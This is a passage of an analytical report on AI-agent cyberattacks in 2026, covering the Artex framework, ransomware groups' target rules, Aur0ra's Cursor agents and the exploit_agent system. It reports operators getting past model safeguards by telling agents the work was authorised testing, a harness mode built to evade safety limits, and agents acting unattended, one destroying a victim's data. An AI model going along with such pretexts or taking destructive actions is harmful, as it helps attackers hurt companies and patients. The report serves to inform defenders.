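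The FBI says that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. That may be true, but none of the cases in the table clearly involves a beginner. The best-documented user, Vapor Panda, had five years' experience and supplied the agents with stolen material. The cases are better evidence that Artex helps skilled attackers get more done.

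#### The European Commission and the American agencies

There is too little evidence to count the European Commission incident as another Chinese attack, even though Chinese groups were using Artex that month. Martin writes only that Artex was "reportedly" behind the incident, and doesn't name an attacker. Bureau of AI lists the Commission among the targets of campaigns linked to Artex.

In November the New York Times reported that the CIA and other spy agencies had found a breach of an intelligence system, with early signs pointing to China. On 4 December it reported that American officials had become more confident and now thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches of government networks. Some officials and experts also thought that China-linked hackers using Artex had probably broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

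"Most likely" is weaker than an indictment or a formal government accusation, but the case doesn't rest on officials alone. SpyCloud, a security firm in Texas, gave the newspaper research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. The newspaper said it wasn't clear how significant the breaches were. Breaking into a system that the CIA uses could mean reading anything from a staff directory to secret reports, and the public doesn't know what the hackers reached.

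### Four official warnings

The FBI said in its 13 November alert that some intrusions using Artex had gone from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. It didn't say this was typical, but an attack that starts at midnight could be over well before anyone arrives at the wholesaler's office.

According to the alert, Artex is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services still running and applications that departments set up on their own. It can also map which organisations trust each other and attack the weakest supplier. Its attempts set off defenders' alarms but come so fast that people struggle to keep up.

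Three European warnings followed in the week of 23 November. In Britain, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* called Artex the framework getting the most attention and named five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Some of the incidents the agency had seen knocked internet-facing services offline, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Heavy automated traffic could take a web shop offline even if the attacker only wanted to break in.

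The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September is hard to measure, because the agency published no count and organisations may have become better at recognising these attacks once they knew what to look for. Still, no comparable rise was visible in September, so the change over two months is probably at least partly real.

On 24 November, Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reported a warning from Italy's computer emergency team about campaigns the team had seen first-hand, in which AI agents broke into a large number of systems within hours. The team named Artex, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent with a mode designed to get past the safety limits of the model it uses. The next day, Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) carried an appeal to chief executives from Andrea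 Quacivi, the head of the national cybersecurity agency, who said that technological debt, the backlog of old systems and postponed repairs, could become fatal.

The Italian bulletin says each of the agents' actions looks like normal traffic, whereas the NCSC calls the attacks noisy and easy to detect. Both can be right, because one login attempt looks ordinary but thousands in an hour don't. A company has to monitor the overall pattern of activity to notice the attack, and many small companies don't monitor activity at all.

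#### Switzerland's five cases

On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed its first cases of attacks with AI agents. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* said that every attack the centre knew of had succeeded. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, said that four out of five had succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, notes that nobody has explained the change. The fifth case may have come in between the two statements.

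Three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland include suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecoms. Four of the five attacks succeeded, including two of those three. Small and medium-sized companies were among the victims. There were no major outages, and the agency hasn't named the victims or said what the attackers took.

The Swiss figure of four out of five isn't comparable to Vapor Panda's nine out of 200, because the two measure different things. CrowdStrike had the attacker's list of targets, including those that resisted the attack. The Swiss agency had reports from victims, and a company that blocks an attack may not notice or report it. The Swiss cases show that agents can get into real companies and infrastructure operators, but not how often attempts succeed.

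The agency also said that the number of attack agents available online, such as Artex and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October, though this does not measure the number of attacks.

### Does it matter that the weaknesses were old?

The weaknesses the NCSC called nothing new included passwords left in shared code, systems with default logins or none at all, and badly configured online services. The Swiss agency also mentions easily guessed passwords and known flaws. The Vapor Panda case fits the pattern, since the Greek government body would have been safer if it had replaced its keys at any time in the previous four years.

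The DIVD attack, which happened in September, before most of the warnings, is an exception to "nothing new". According to DIVD's account, as Bot Mutiny relays it, the attacker used two zero-days and went from first access to complete control of a machine in 12 minutes. DIVD attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously. The agent sent more than 450,000 requests and wrote 2,500 scripts. This doesn't contradict the NCSC, which was describing the incidents it had seen.

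A week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC called AISI's Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability", KBY Technologies reports. The post was about attacks that had already happened, mostly with cheap models, while the later statement was about what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do in a test. Because Artex can work with many models, the gap between real attacks and these test results may close once open-weight models catch up.

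The NCSC's point is mostly good news for companies, because they can fix old weaknesses with existing methods. The agency thinks best practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But Horne warned that attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had put up with for years. If the furniture wholesaler has an old supplier page with a bad password, attackers are much more likely to attack it than they were last year, even though the page is no weaker.

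The claim that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offer is also true only in a narrow sense. Attackers could always have tried every known method on every system of 200 organisations, but almost none of them had the staff to do it.

### Why taking the code down didn't work

The developer removed Artex from GitHub, but copies that people had already downloaded still work as well as before, because Artex, like EternalBlue, doesn't need its developer's permission to run.

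Withdrawing the tool probably did some good. It made the tool a little harder for newcomers to find, and the copy with a backdoor gives them reason to distrust unofficial versions. Attackers who only have the last public version may also miss later improvements, unless they buy the commercial version or make their own. These obstacles hinder casual criminals more than state espionage groups, which have programmers who can check a copy for backdoors and improve it themselves.

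Any other free framework in Miessler's index could take Artex's place, and the NCSC commented that "different tools come and go". Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treats Artex as one example of a wider move by the more advanced attackers from asking a chatbot for help to running agents. PentAGI or CyberStrikeAI might have been in the headlines instead, perhaps some weeks later, if the developer had never published Artex.

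Restricting access to the models is more promising, because Artex doesn't work without one. Vapor Panda used DeepSeek and a commercial subscription model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The commercial model's maker could close the account and look for others sending similar requests. Nobody can do that when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. This makes the cheapest models, which are the most popular with Artex users, the hardest to take away.

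The developer had the most control over Artex at the point of publication, and could have given it only to security firms that applied, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their least restricted models. Some of those firms would probably have leaked it eventually, but even a few months' delay might have helped. However, a lone engineer who releases free software has little reason to vet users, and GitHub can't easily tell which tools attackers will adopt.

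### Telling one attacker from another

Investigators often identify attackers by distinctive clues, such as malware the attackers wrote themselves, particular servers, or habits in how they type commands and when they work. Artex removes several of these clues because many groups have the same framework, and its agents write the commands and can work around the clock. A company can use traces like those Huntress describes to detect that Artex was in its network, but not to identify who was running it.

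The tool's origin is also weak evidence of who is using it. A Chinese engineer wrote Artex, but Microsoft says that North Korean groups use it too. In October, two Chinese groups, Vapor Panda and Storm-0940, were running large Artex campaigns, and CrowdStrike had to state that the two were separate.

CrowdStrike could identify Vapor Panda largely because the attackers made mistakes and kept older habits. Their control server exposed the transcripts, and they installed BLOODALCHEMY, a backdoor derived from one called ShadowPad, on victims' machines. The Chinese instructions and time stamps suggest where the operator was, but they are weaker clues because a Chinese criminal would leave the same ones and someone else could fake them. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike also studied the attacker's servers but still called the attacker unknown.

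This matters because attackers are restrained by fear of arrest or retaliation, which depends on how likely they are to be identified. The United States took more than three years to charge the Russian officers behind NotPetya, even though they used malware made for that attack. A government that can say only that China was "most likely" responsible will find it harder to justify sanctions, and even harder to persuade its allies to join them. Criminals also benefit, because police may be slower to start looking for a thief if every Artex intrusion could be Chinese espionage.

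If the wholesaler finds traces of Artex on its file server, it can't tell from them whether to expect a ransom demand, a quiet theft of customer records or nothing at all. Its insurance coverage may also depend on whether the attacker worked for a state.

AI attacks do leave some new evidence. Agents keep detailed records of what they tried and why, and a model's maker, such as Anthropic, can see which account sent the requests. Investigators who get access to either may learn more about an operation than they could from ordinary malware. But they would have neither if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately and secured the control server.

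## Ransomware groups, their limits on targets and their use of AI agents

Many ransomware groups publish rules about which organisations their affiliates may attack. The groups nearly always spare Russia and its neighbours, but they have followed their rules about hospitals, schools and fuel supplies much less reliably. In 2026 at least one group began using AI agents inside victims' networks, which may weaken those rules further.

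### How the business works

A ransomware operator writes the encrypting software and runs the website where victims negotiate. Affiliates break into companies, often with access they have bought from a broker, and launderers turn the cryptocurrency into usable money. Some of the best evidence comes from LockBit, because in May 2025 someone broke into the website its affiliates used and published the database. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, uses that database to reconstruct about four months of LockBit's business.

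LockBit charged new affiliates a $777 entry fee and did not vet them. An affiliate typed a victim's web address and estimated revenue into a form on LockBit's site, which produced a copy of the ransomware for that victim. Once the affiliate had encrypted the victim's files, a ransom note directed the victim to a chat page, where the affiliate named a price. A victim who agreed paid the affiliate, who passed 20 per cent to LockBit's administrator. The administrator handed over the decryption tool, which affiliates never controlled, only after receiving this share. In most other schemes the operator collects the ransom and pays the affiliate.

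Only 10 of the 75 registered affiliates received a ransom, and 18 of 118 victims paid. The payments totalled about $2.5 million, and a single payment made up 86 per cent of that.

Victims lose money even if they refuse to pay. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a mean recovery cost of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, based on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations that had suffered an attack. Sophos also found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees, slightly smaller than the furniture wholesaler, were falling behind larger ones at stopping an attack before encryption.

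### The safe haven

Many of the big ransomware groups speak Russian and have members in Russia. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes the protection they get there as conditional. After Western governments moved against payment services that ransomware groups used, Russian investigators said in 2024 that they had arrested nearly 100 people. Senior figures from the Conti group, some of whom, according to leaked chats, had contacts in Russian intelligence, have mostly avoided arrest. Russian courts gave members of another group, REvil, suspended sentences. Recorded Future treats these events as signs, not proof, of what the Russian state wants.

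In return, the groups spare domestic victims. They forbid attacks on the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), which consists of Russia and several other former Soviet republics. Since May 2024 Recorded Future has also seen operators block attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Sympathy for the victims does not easily explain that addition.

Other rules vary by group. Anubis and PlayBoy don't allow attacks on non-profits, health care or government. In January 2025 a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 published a more detailed list. It exempted hospitals but not dental clinics or private plastic surgeons, schools but not major universities, and any company with less than $4 million in annual revenue. Babuk 2.0 was mostly a scam that relisted other groups' victims, but it wrote the list to attract affiliates, so the list probably resembles what they expected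 to see. It protects organisations that can't pay much and those where an attack would make national news, so it doesn't protect the furniture wholesaler.

### Colonial Pipeline and DarkSide's promise

DarkSide was a ransomware group that advertised on Russian hacker forums and designed its software to avoid computers in the CIS, according to the security firm Arete. It had said since 2020 that it would not attack hospitals, schools, charities or governments, but its list did not include pipelines.

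On 7 May 2021 an affiliate of the ransomware group DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attacker had used a stolen password to log in to an old remote-access account that required no second login step. Colonial shut the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it five days later, by which time panic buying had emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. The company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million at the time, and the US Justice Department later recovered most of the coins.

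Three days after the attack, DarkSide said its goal was to make money, not to cause problems for society. It promised to check each company its affiliates wanted to encrypt. Nobody could test the promise, because within days the group told affiliates it had lost its servers and was closing under American pressure.

Some of the same people apparently continued under other names. BlackMatter appeared in July 2021 with a list of forbidden targets, which now included pipelines, and shut down that November. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, emerged the same month. The FBI later said that many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide or BlackMatter.

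### ALPHV and Change Healthcare

By September 2023 ALPHV's affiliates had compromised more than 1,000 organisations and received nearly $300 million in ransoms, according to the FBI and CISA (2023). The group's ban on attacking hospitals was not very effective. In early 2023 it attacked Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital network in Pennsylvania, and published clinical photographs of cancer patients.

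In December 2023 the FBI seized ALPHV's websites and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. ALPHV briefly took back its main site. Its administrator then announced that affiliates could attack hospitals, nuclear power stations or anything else outside the CIS, and raised their share to 90 per cent.

Two months later, the FBI and two other US agencies reported that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims ALPHV had named since mid-December. They thought this was probably a response to the administrator's post. SC Magazine reported that most of the victims were in health care, a stronger claim than the agencies made.

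Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handles insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the American health system. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that an attacker logged in on 12 February 2024 with stolen credentials, through a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication. The attacker moved through the network for nine days and then deployed ALPHV's ransomware. The damage was enormous:

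- **People:** the attack exposed the data of about 193 million people.
- **Hospitals:** in a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent reported effects on patient care.
- **The company:** UnitedHealth put its costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.
- **The ransom:** UnitedHealth paid $22 million, so it lost roughly $140 for every dollar the criminals received.

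UnitedHealth paid the ransom to protect patients' data, but ALPHV's operators no longer needed anyone to trust them. They kept the whole ransom, put up a fake police notice and disappeared. The affiliate, known as "notchy", complained on a forum about not being paid and claimed to still have the data. A second group, RansomHub, then demanded another payment.

The attack followed the FBI's operation but might well have happened without it. ALPHV's affiliates had attacked health organisations before, and an unprotected portal at a company this rich would have attracted other groups too. The Justice Department estimated that the decryption tool had already saved victims about $68 million in ransom demands.

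In a smaller case in September 2025, a group called Radiant stole data on about 8,000 children from Kido, a nursery chain based in London, posted some of their photographs and phoned parents. After public outrage and criticism from other criminals, the group removed the pictures, apologised and said it had deleted everything, which nobody outside the group can verify. Police arrested two 17-year-olds a few days later.

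### Do the limits follow profit and fear of the police?

If ransomware groups limit their targets out of self-interest, they would be expected to exempt victims who can't pay or who would bring the police, and to drop an exemption when it stops being useful. The history of DarkSide and ALPHV fits this prediction well. Sophos' *どれにしようかな?*, a study of how ransomware groups choose victims, also concludes that they avoid hospitals and critical infrastructure to keep the police away, and that the groups' moral explanations for doing so are unsupported. North Korea's state-backed ransomware attackers, who have little reason to fear their own police, have concentrated on health care, possibly because hospitals are the most likely to pay.

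Gangs have sometimes given victims a decryption key for nothing, which looks like evidence against this explanation because they could have sold it.

| Victim | What the gang did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf University Hospital, September 2020 | Gave the key and dropped its demand after police explained that it had hit a hospital, not the university | An ambulance had to take a woman to another city, where she died; prosecutors could not show that the attack caused her death |
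| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | Conti gave the key after six days | Conti still threatened to publish patients' data, and full recovery took about four months |
| SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, December 2022 | LockBit gave the key after 13 days, apologised and said it had expelled the affiliate | The hospital had already restored many of its systems |

The Düsseldorf attackers are the most likely to have acted on a moral scruple, because they had apparently made a mistake and asked for nothing more, though they had also just heard from the police. Conti gave up less than it seems, because the Irish government had publicly refused to pay and the group kept its threat to publish the data. Conti had also attacked a week after the Colonial Pipeline attack, when ransomware was already drawing unusual political attention.

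LockBit's apology for the SickKids attack is hard to see as principled. Four months earlier, its ransomware had hit a hospital in Corbeil-Essonnes, near Paris. The attackers demanded $10 million and published patients' data when the hospital didn't pay. Individual criminals may well feel bad about attacking a children's hospital, but a consistent objection to attacking hospitals would have applied in both cases.

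Police pressure can make a group more careful while it still has something to protect, but a group that has just been raided may take more risks because it needs money quickly and has little reputation left to lose. ALPHV dropped its ban on hospitals after the FBI's seizure. After a police operation against LockBit in February 2024, the group opened its programme to anyone with $777, which Gray and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make up for lost income.

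The operation clearly hurt LockBit, though probably by less than the study's main figures suggest. Gray and colleagues calculate that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54 per cent to 11.5 per cent. But for the earlier period they give 80 as both the number of paying victims and the number of affiliates who got paid, even though LockBit's website had named 1,876 victims. The 54 per cent therefore seems to describe affiliates rather than victims. The share of registered affiliates who ever received a ransom is a more comparable measure, and it fell from 41 to 13 per cent. Even this may exaggerate the decline, because the later affiliates had only about four months to get paid.

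### Why operators struggle to enforce their rules

The LockBit data suggests that a ransomware operator could do some checking of its affiliates' victims. Affiliates created only about nine copies of the ransomware a day, and a median of 3.7 days passed between the creation of a copy and the system first recording an infected victim, so the administrator had time to look up the victims' names. However, affiliates entered those names themselves and could have entered false ones. The administrator would also have lost a possible 20 per cent commission on every victim refused.

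Sophos says that inexperienced affiliates may not fully realise whom they are attacking until they have stolen the data and deployed the ransomware. Its example is a Qilin affiliate's attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, and one later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Sophos thinks the affiliate almost certainly didn't foresee the damage. Qilin told journalists that it had attacked deliberately as a political protest, but a group has obvious reasons to claim that a mistake was deliberate.

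Punishing an affiliate afterwards doesn't achieve much either. Affiliates move between groups for better terms, and an expelled one can join another for a few hundred dollars. In 2022 someone leaked LockBit's tool for building ransomware, so some people use the group's software without belonging to it. The operator's main power is its control of the decryption tool. The operator can give a hospital the tool for free, as LockBit did with SickKids, but only after the hospital has lost its systems.

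### Aur0ra's agents

Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora, is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that researchers first described in May 2026. The group used Cursor, a commercial AI coding assistant that can also run commands. Researchers know this partly because someone in the group left a server directory open to the internet.

Sophos recovered files left by the AI coding tool Cursor in late August, and *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes their contents. People broke into the victims' networks and gave the AI agents remote-access logins, targets and goals. The agents mapped the networks, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little guidance. In some networks they gained control of the domain. People then deployed the ransomware.

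The operators told the agents that the work was authorised testing, as GTG-1002 had done a year earlier. They also corrected the agents when necessary, and one operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find a quieter method. A ransomware affiliate has to stay unnoticed until the encryption starts, whereas Vapor Panda could risk being noticed with Artex.

Reports on Aur0ra contain several counts that are easy to confuse:

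- **33 victims** appear in a public count of the group's leak site, where it names organisations to put pressure on them, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026).
- **More than 20 organisations** appear in the files of one affiliate, and the leak site has since named four of them. These figures come from CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K*.
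- **10 targets** faced hands-on attacks by Cursor's agent, after somebody had supplied credentials or another way in.
- **Three victims** in whose networks agents gained control of the domain later appeared on the leak site.

The Hacker News describes the analyses by CloudSEK and another firm, Gambit Security, as independent, but Markovic notes that both apparently used the same exposed directory. The analyses therefore confirm each other less strongly than separate discoveries would.

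The three leak-site victims show that extortion followed the agents' work, but not that the affiliates needed agents to succeed or how much time the agents saved. Three is a minimum, because groups often leave a victim off the site if it pays quickly. In CloudSEK's files, victims appeared on the site about two weeks to two months after the affiliate's recorded access. The agents may have shortened the middle of the attack, but the whole attack still took weeks.

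The group's one visible limit on targets, avoiding CIS countries, still held when the affiliate used AI. CloudSEK found no address or domain from a CIS country in three months of target lists, scans and logs. Otherwise the affiliate seems to have attacked whatever was available, including manufacturers, food companies and pharmaceutical distributors. Aur0ra negotiates the affiliate's share for each victim, and the share ranged from 54 to 79 per cent in the payments CloudSEK traced. These terms give an affiliate good reason to consider a victim's revenue, but not necessarily its type of business.

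### The 3AM attack on UK schools

The evidence of AI use is weaker in an attack by an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM. In September 2026, the affiliate broke into a UK school and used ordinary Windows tools to connect its network to those of other schools. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) reports that the security company Bitdefender investigated the attack and considers it a hybrid of human and AI work.

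Baciu infers, mainly from the timing of the commands, that a person chose each task and a language model handled the retries. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker changed one part of it, and 47 seconds after that rewrote it for a different tool. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it. Across nine retries, the gap was 40 to 101 seconds, however large the change, while new tasks took minutes to begin.

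The attacker also made mistakes about a backup program's interface that suggested a model was writing from memory, and left numbered versions of the same script. But Bitdefender observed only behaviour that resembled a model's, and never had access to the attacker's own machine. Baciu says the company can't document which model the attacker used, where it ran or whether a person was copying text back and forth.

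That caution is justified, because the retries weren't especially fast. Gaps of 40 to 101 seconds correspond to about 36 to 90 commands an hour. Trent puts the maximum for a person typing at about 40 an hour, while Huntress saw more than 270 from Artex. The timings fit someone pasting a chatbot's suggestions by hand about as well as they fit an automated agent. Nine retries are also a small sample. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, says that the attackers relied "heavily on AI", but the evidence can't establish that.

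### Where the 84 per cent figure comes from

In October 2026 CBS News reported a much larger claim in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*. Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, so the figure measures what people at the victims' companies believed or had been told. Even Bitdefender's investigators couldn't be sure whether the attacker in the 3AM case used AI.

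It is also unclear whether the figure is a share of attacks, as Semperis says, or of surveyed victims, as CBS News says. The two differ because 69 per cent of respondents said that ransomware groups had targeted them more than once in a year. Semperis also reports that 40 per cent of respondents suffered an "AI-based" attack and that 44 per cent of victims said attackers had exploited their own AI systems. These percentages add up to 84, which may be how Semperis got its headline figure. If so, the total includes attacks on a company's chatbot by criminals who used no AI.

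Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), another survey by a security company, found that 65 per cent of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. That is a different question with the same weakness. Neither number is a usable estimate of how many ransomware attacks involve AI agents, and nobody seems to have a good one. Sophos (2026) makes the more modest claim that AI has so far made familiar attacks faster rather than creating new kinds, and this fits the Aur0ra evidence better.

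### What automation may do to restraint

AI agents could lead to more hospitals being harmed even if attackers are no more willing to harm them. An affiliate who spends a week inside a network by hand will usually notice that it belongs to a hospital. Someone who gives agents twenty sets of stolen logins and reads their summaries a few days later might not, because the summaries will probably be about passwords and servers.

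Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed a card-theft campaign in which a criminal ran three free AI systems against hundreds of online shops, almost unattended. Between 10 and 15 September the systems began 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. If $25 is the cost of each attempt, each success cost about $97. In one case an agent destroyed a victim's data while cleaning up after itself. A thief who wants to keep collecting card numbers has a reason not to wreck the shop, but this didn't protect the victim because nobody was checking what the agent deleted.

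Agents may also help people succeed who would previously have failed. Most of LockBit's users created ransomware, but very few got paid, and Gray and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a lack of technical skill. If agents supplied that skill, more attacks would come from the inexperienced affiliates who don't know whom they have hit. There is little sign of this yet. Aur0ra's affiliate already had a large collection of tools and knew how to use them. Agents that are good at lateral movement also wouldn't solve LockBit's other problem, that 63 of the 81 victims who negotiated never paid.

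A program can compare a victim's address with a list of Russian ones, which may help explain why the CIS rule is so reliable. A ban on hospitals is harder to automate because it takes more judgement. Change Healthcare processed payments and Synnovis tested blood, so a simple search for hospitals would have missed both. A language model could probably work out what such companies do and whom they serve at almost no cost, so an operator who wanted to do the vetting DarkSide promised in 2021 could do it far more cheaply today.

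It is harder to predict whether operators will want to spare hospitals. A group with more victims than it can negotiate with would lose little by giving up a few hospitals. But it could also choose the victims most likely to pay quickly, and a hospital with patients at risk would be among them. A group that still fears the police might spare hospitals, but ALPHV in its last three months would probably have pursued them for quick payment.

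## Criminals who automate the finding and exploiting of software flaws

Aur0ra's AI agents could start only after someone gave them access to the network. Finding a new way in often takes rarer skills than moving through the network afterwards, and many criminals buy access or reuse other people's exploits instead. During 2026, Google's threat researchers found criminals using AI to find new ways in as well. By November, the researchers had found a system that identified a flaw from its published fix, wrote an exploit and attacked, without anyone approving any of the steps.

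### A way around the second login step

In May Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described prominent cybercriminals who were planning a mass attack together. They had a zero-day in a popular free tool for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw let them get past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password.

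The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the program that made it skip the second check in certain circumstances. An attacker still needed a valid password, but criminals have plenty of stolen ones.

Attackers had got into Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare through accounts without a second login step. The companies at risk from this flaw had followed the standard advice and added that step, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

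Ordinary testing tools are bad at finding this kind of mistake. Some feed a program random input and wait for a crash, while others trace whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. This flaw caused no crash, because the program did what the developer had written. Google thinks the best models are good at noticing when an exception in the code defeats the purpose of the code around it, though they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

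Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. Much of the evidence is the exploit's style. It had long explanatory notes like a tutorial's, detailed help menus and a tidy textbook layout. It also included a severity score, which the model had apparently made up and which a criminal has no obvious reason to add to a private tool.

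These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have noticed the exception and asked a chatbot to write the code. Models are good at finding this type of flaw, but people find such flaws too.

Google told the tool's maker about the flaw before seeing any mass attack, and says this "may have prevented" the exploit's use. That caution is sensible, because the criminals might already have used the exploit quietly, and nobody outside the group knows how close they were to starting a mass attack.

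### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In September, Google reported another case, which involved no new technique. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker used a prompt and a set of prepared instructions to build, with an AI coding chatbot, a system that scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected their credentials. The system's agents fixed errors as they came up and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from.

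Planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials. One badly configured server can expose hundreds of passwords and keys, so the number of companies affected may be much smaller. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, work on this scale and at this speed usually takes a larger group with more resources.

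The agents ran in the first victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses. Other companies were less likely to block it, and those that traced the attack would first have found another victim. The ShinyHunters affiliates who used a stolen AI key had also made their attacks look like a victim's activity.

Google also found an exposed server running a platform called Recon, which organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services, and checked whether they worked. Checking them by hand is tedious, but stolen credentials are much more useful to a thief who knows which ones still work.

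John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". In the six-hour case, a company that noticed the theft the next morning would have been too late to stop it, but could still have changed its passwords before anyone used them.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

Repairing a software flaw changes the program, and anyone with both versions can see what changed. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's web shop lets customers look up their invoices, and an update adds a check that the invoice belongs to the customer asking for it. The change reveals that the old version would show anybody's invoice to anyone. Shops that haven't installed the update still have the flaw, so they need to install it before attackers work out the flaw and exploit it.

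Attackers have long built exploits by studying software updates, and in 2008 computer scientists led by David Brumley showed that a program could generate exploits from Microsoft's fixes. But an update often contains many changes unrelated to security. Someone has to find the change that fixes the flaw, work out how to reach the flaw and write an exploit that works on other people's machines. That used to take a specialist, and there were too few specialists to study every update to every program.

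The system that Google reported in November, exploit_agent, continuously turned security patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google found it on an exposed server, connected to several frontier models and to others that the operators ran themselves. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

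Google thinks attackers may find studying fixes more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because the amount of material to examine is limited. A search for an unknown flaw may cover millions of lines of code and find nothing, whereas a fix narrows the search to the lines that changed, and the attacker already knows that at least one of those changes corrected a flaw.

Software makers are fixing record numbers of flaws, partly with the help of models like Claude Mythos, but a system like exploit_agent can use each fix to try to develop an attack. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, since attackers could find them anyway. Companies that install updates quickly benefit from the fixes, while slower ones may end up in more danger than before.

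#### Who ran it

There is little evidence about who the operators were. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the attribution is based on Russian comments in the code, and that Google didn't name a group or a state. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter the keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat".

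That comment sounds like something an AI coding assistant would write to its user. If so, the user probably wrote to the assistant in Russian. This would be decent evidence of a Russian speaker, but Russian is widely spoken outside Russia and anyone can plant a comment. The person who set up the framework may also not have written it.

The same server held data taken from victims, which suggests the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Their motive may have been political or commercial, or they may just have had a list of French sites. French targets also fit the rule among Russian-speaking criminals against attacking former Soviet states, but so would targets almost anywhere else.

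The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script deleted web shells left by rival attackers, which protects the operators' income but does not help the website's owner. The makers of Adylkuzz did something similar in 2017, when they shut other criminals out of the computers Adylkuzz had infected.

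Systems like exploit_agent leave a lot of traces because they try many things quickly, without instructions to be careful. Riley reports that this makes them easier to detect for now.

Google learned about exploit_agent because its operators left a server exposed, as Vapor Panda and Aur0ra's affiliate had done. Much of the detailed evidence about AI-run attacks therefore comes from careless attackers. More careful attackers might have tools that are harder to detect, or might have been running something like exploit_agent for longer.

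### Was this the first fully automated attack?

Google's claim is narrower than some of the headlines. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the November report, called the intrusion "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break in. Otto writes that no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

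Other attacks have a claim to the title, depending on what counts as automatic.

| Case | What people did | What ran without them |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Built the worm around a stolen exploit | The search for victims, the break-ins and the encryption |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | Most of the technical work |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Chose the victim and set up the servers | Most of a ransomware attack |
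| DIVD, September 2026 | Not publicly known | An attack with two zero-days, which DIVD attributed to an agent acting autonomously |
| exploit_agent, reported in November 2026 | Set up the system and connected it to AI models | Finding flaws from fixes, writing exploits and attacking |

The security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to a criminal whose AI agent attacked a company's database server. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Michael Clark of Sysdig as saying that the model's own decisions drove the attack "end-to-end". The agent got in through a known flaw, stole credentials, encrypted and destroyed data, and left a ransom note. It ran a corrected version of its code 31 seconds after one failure.

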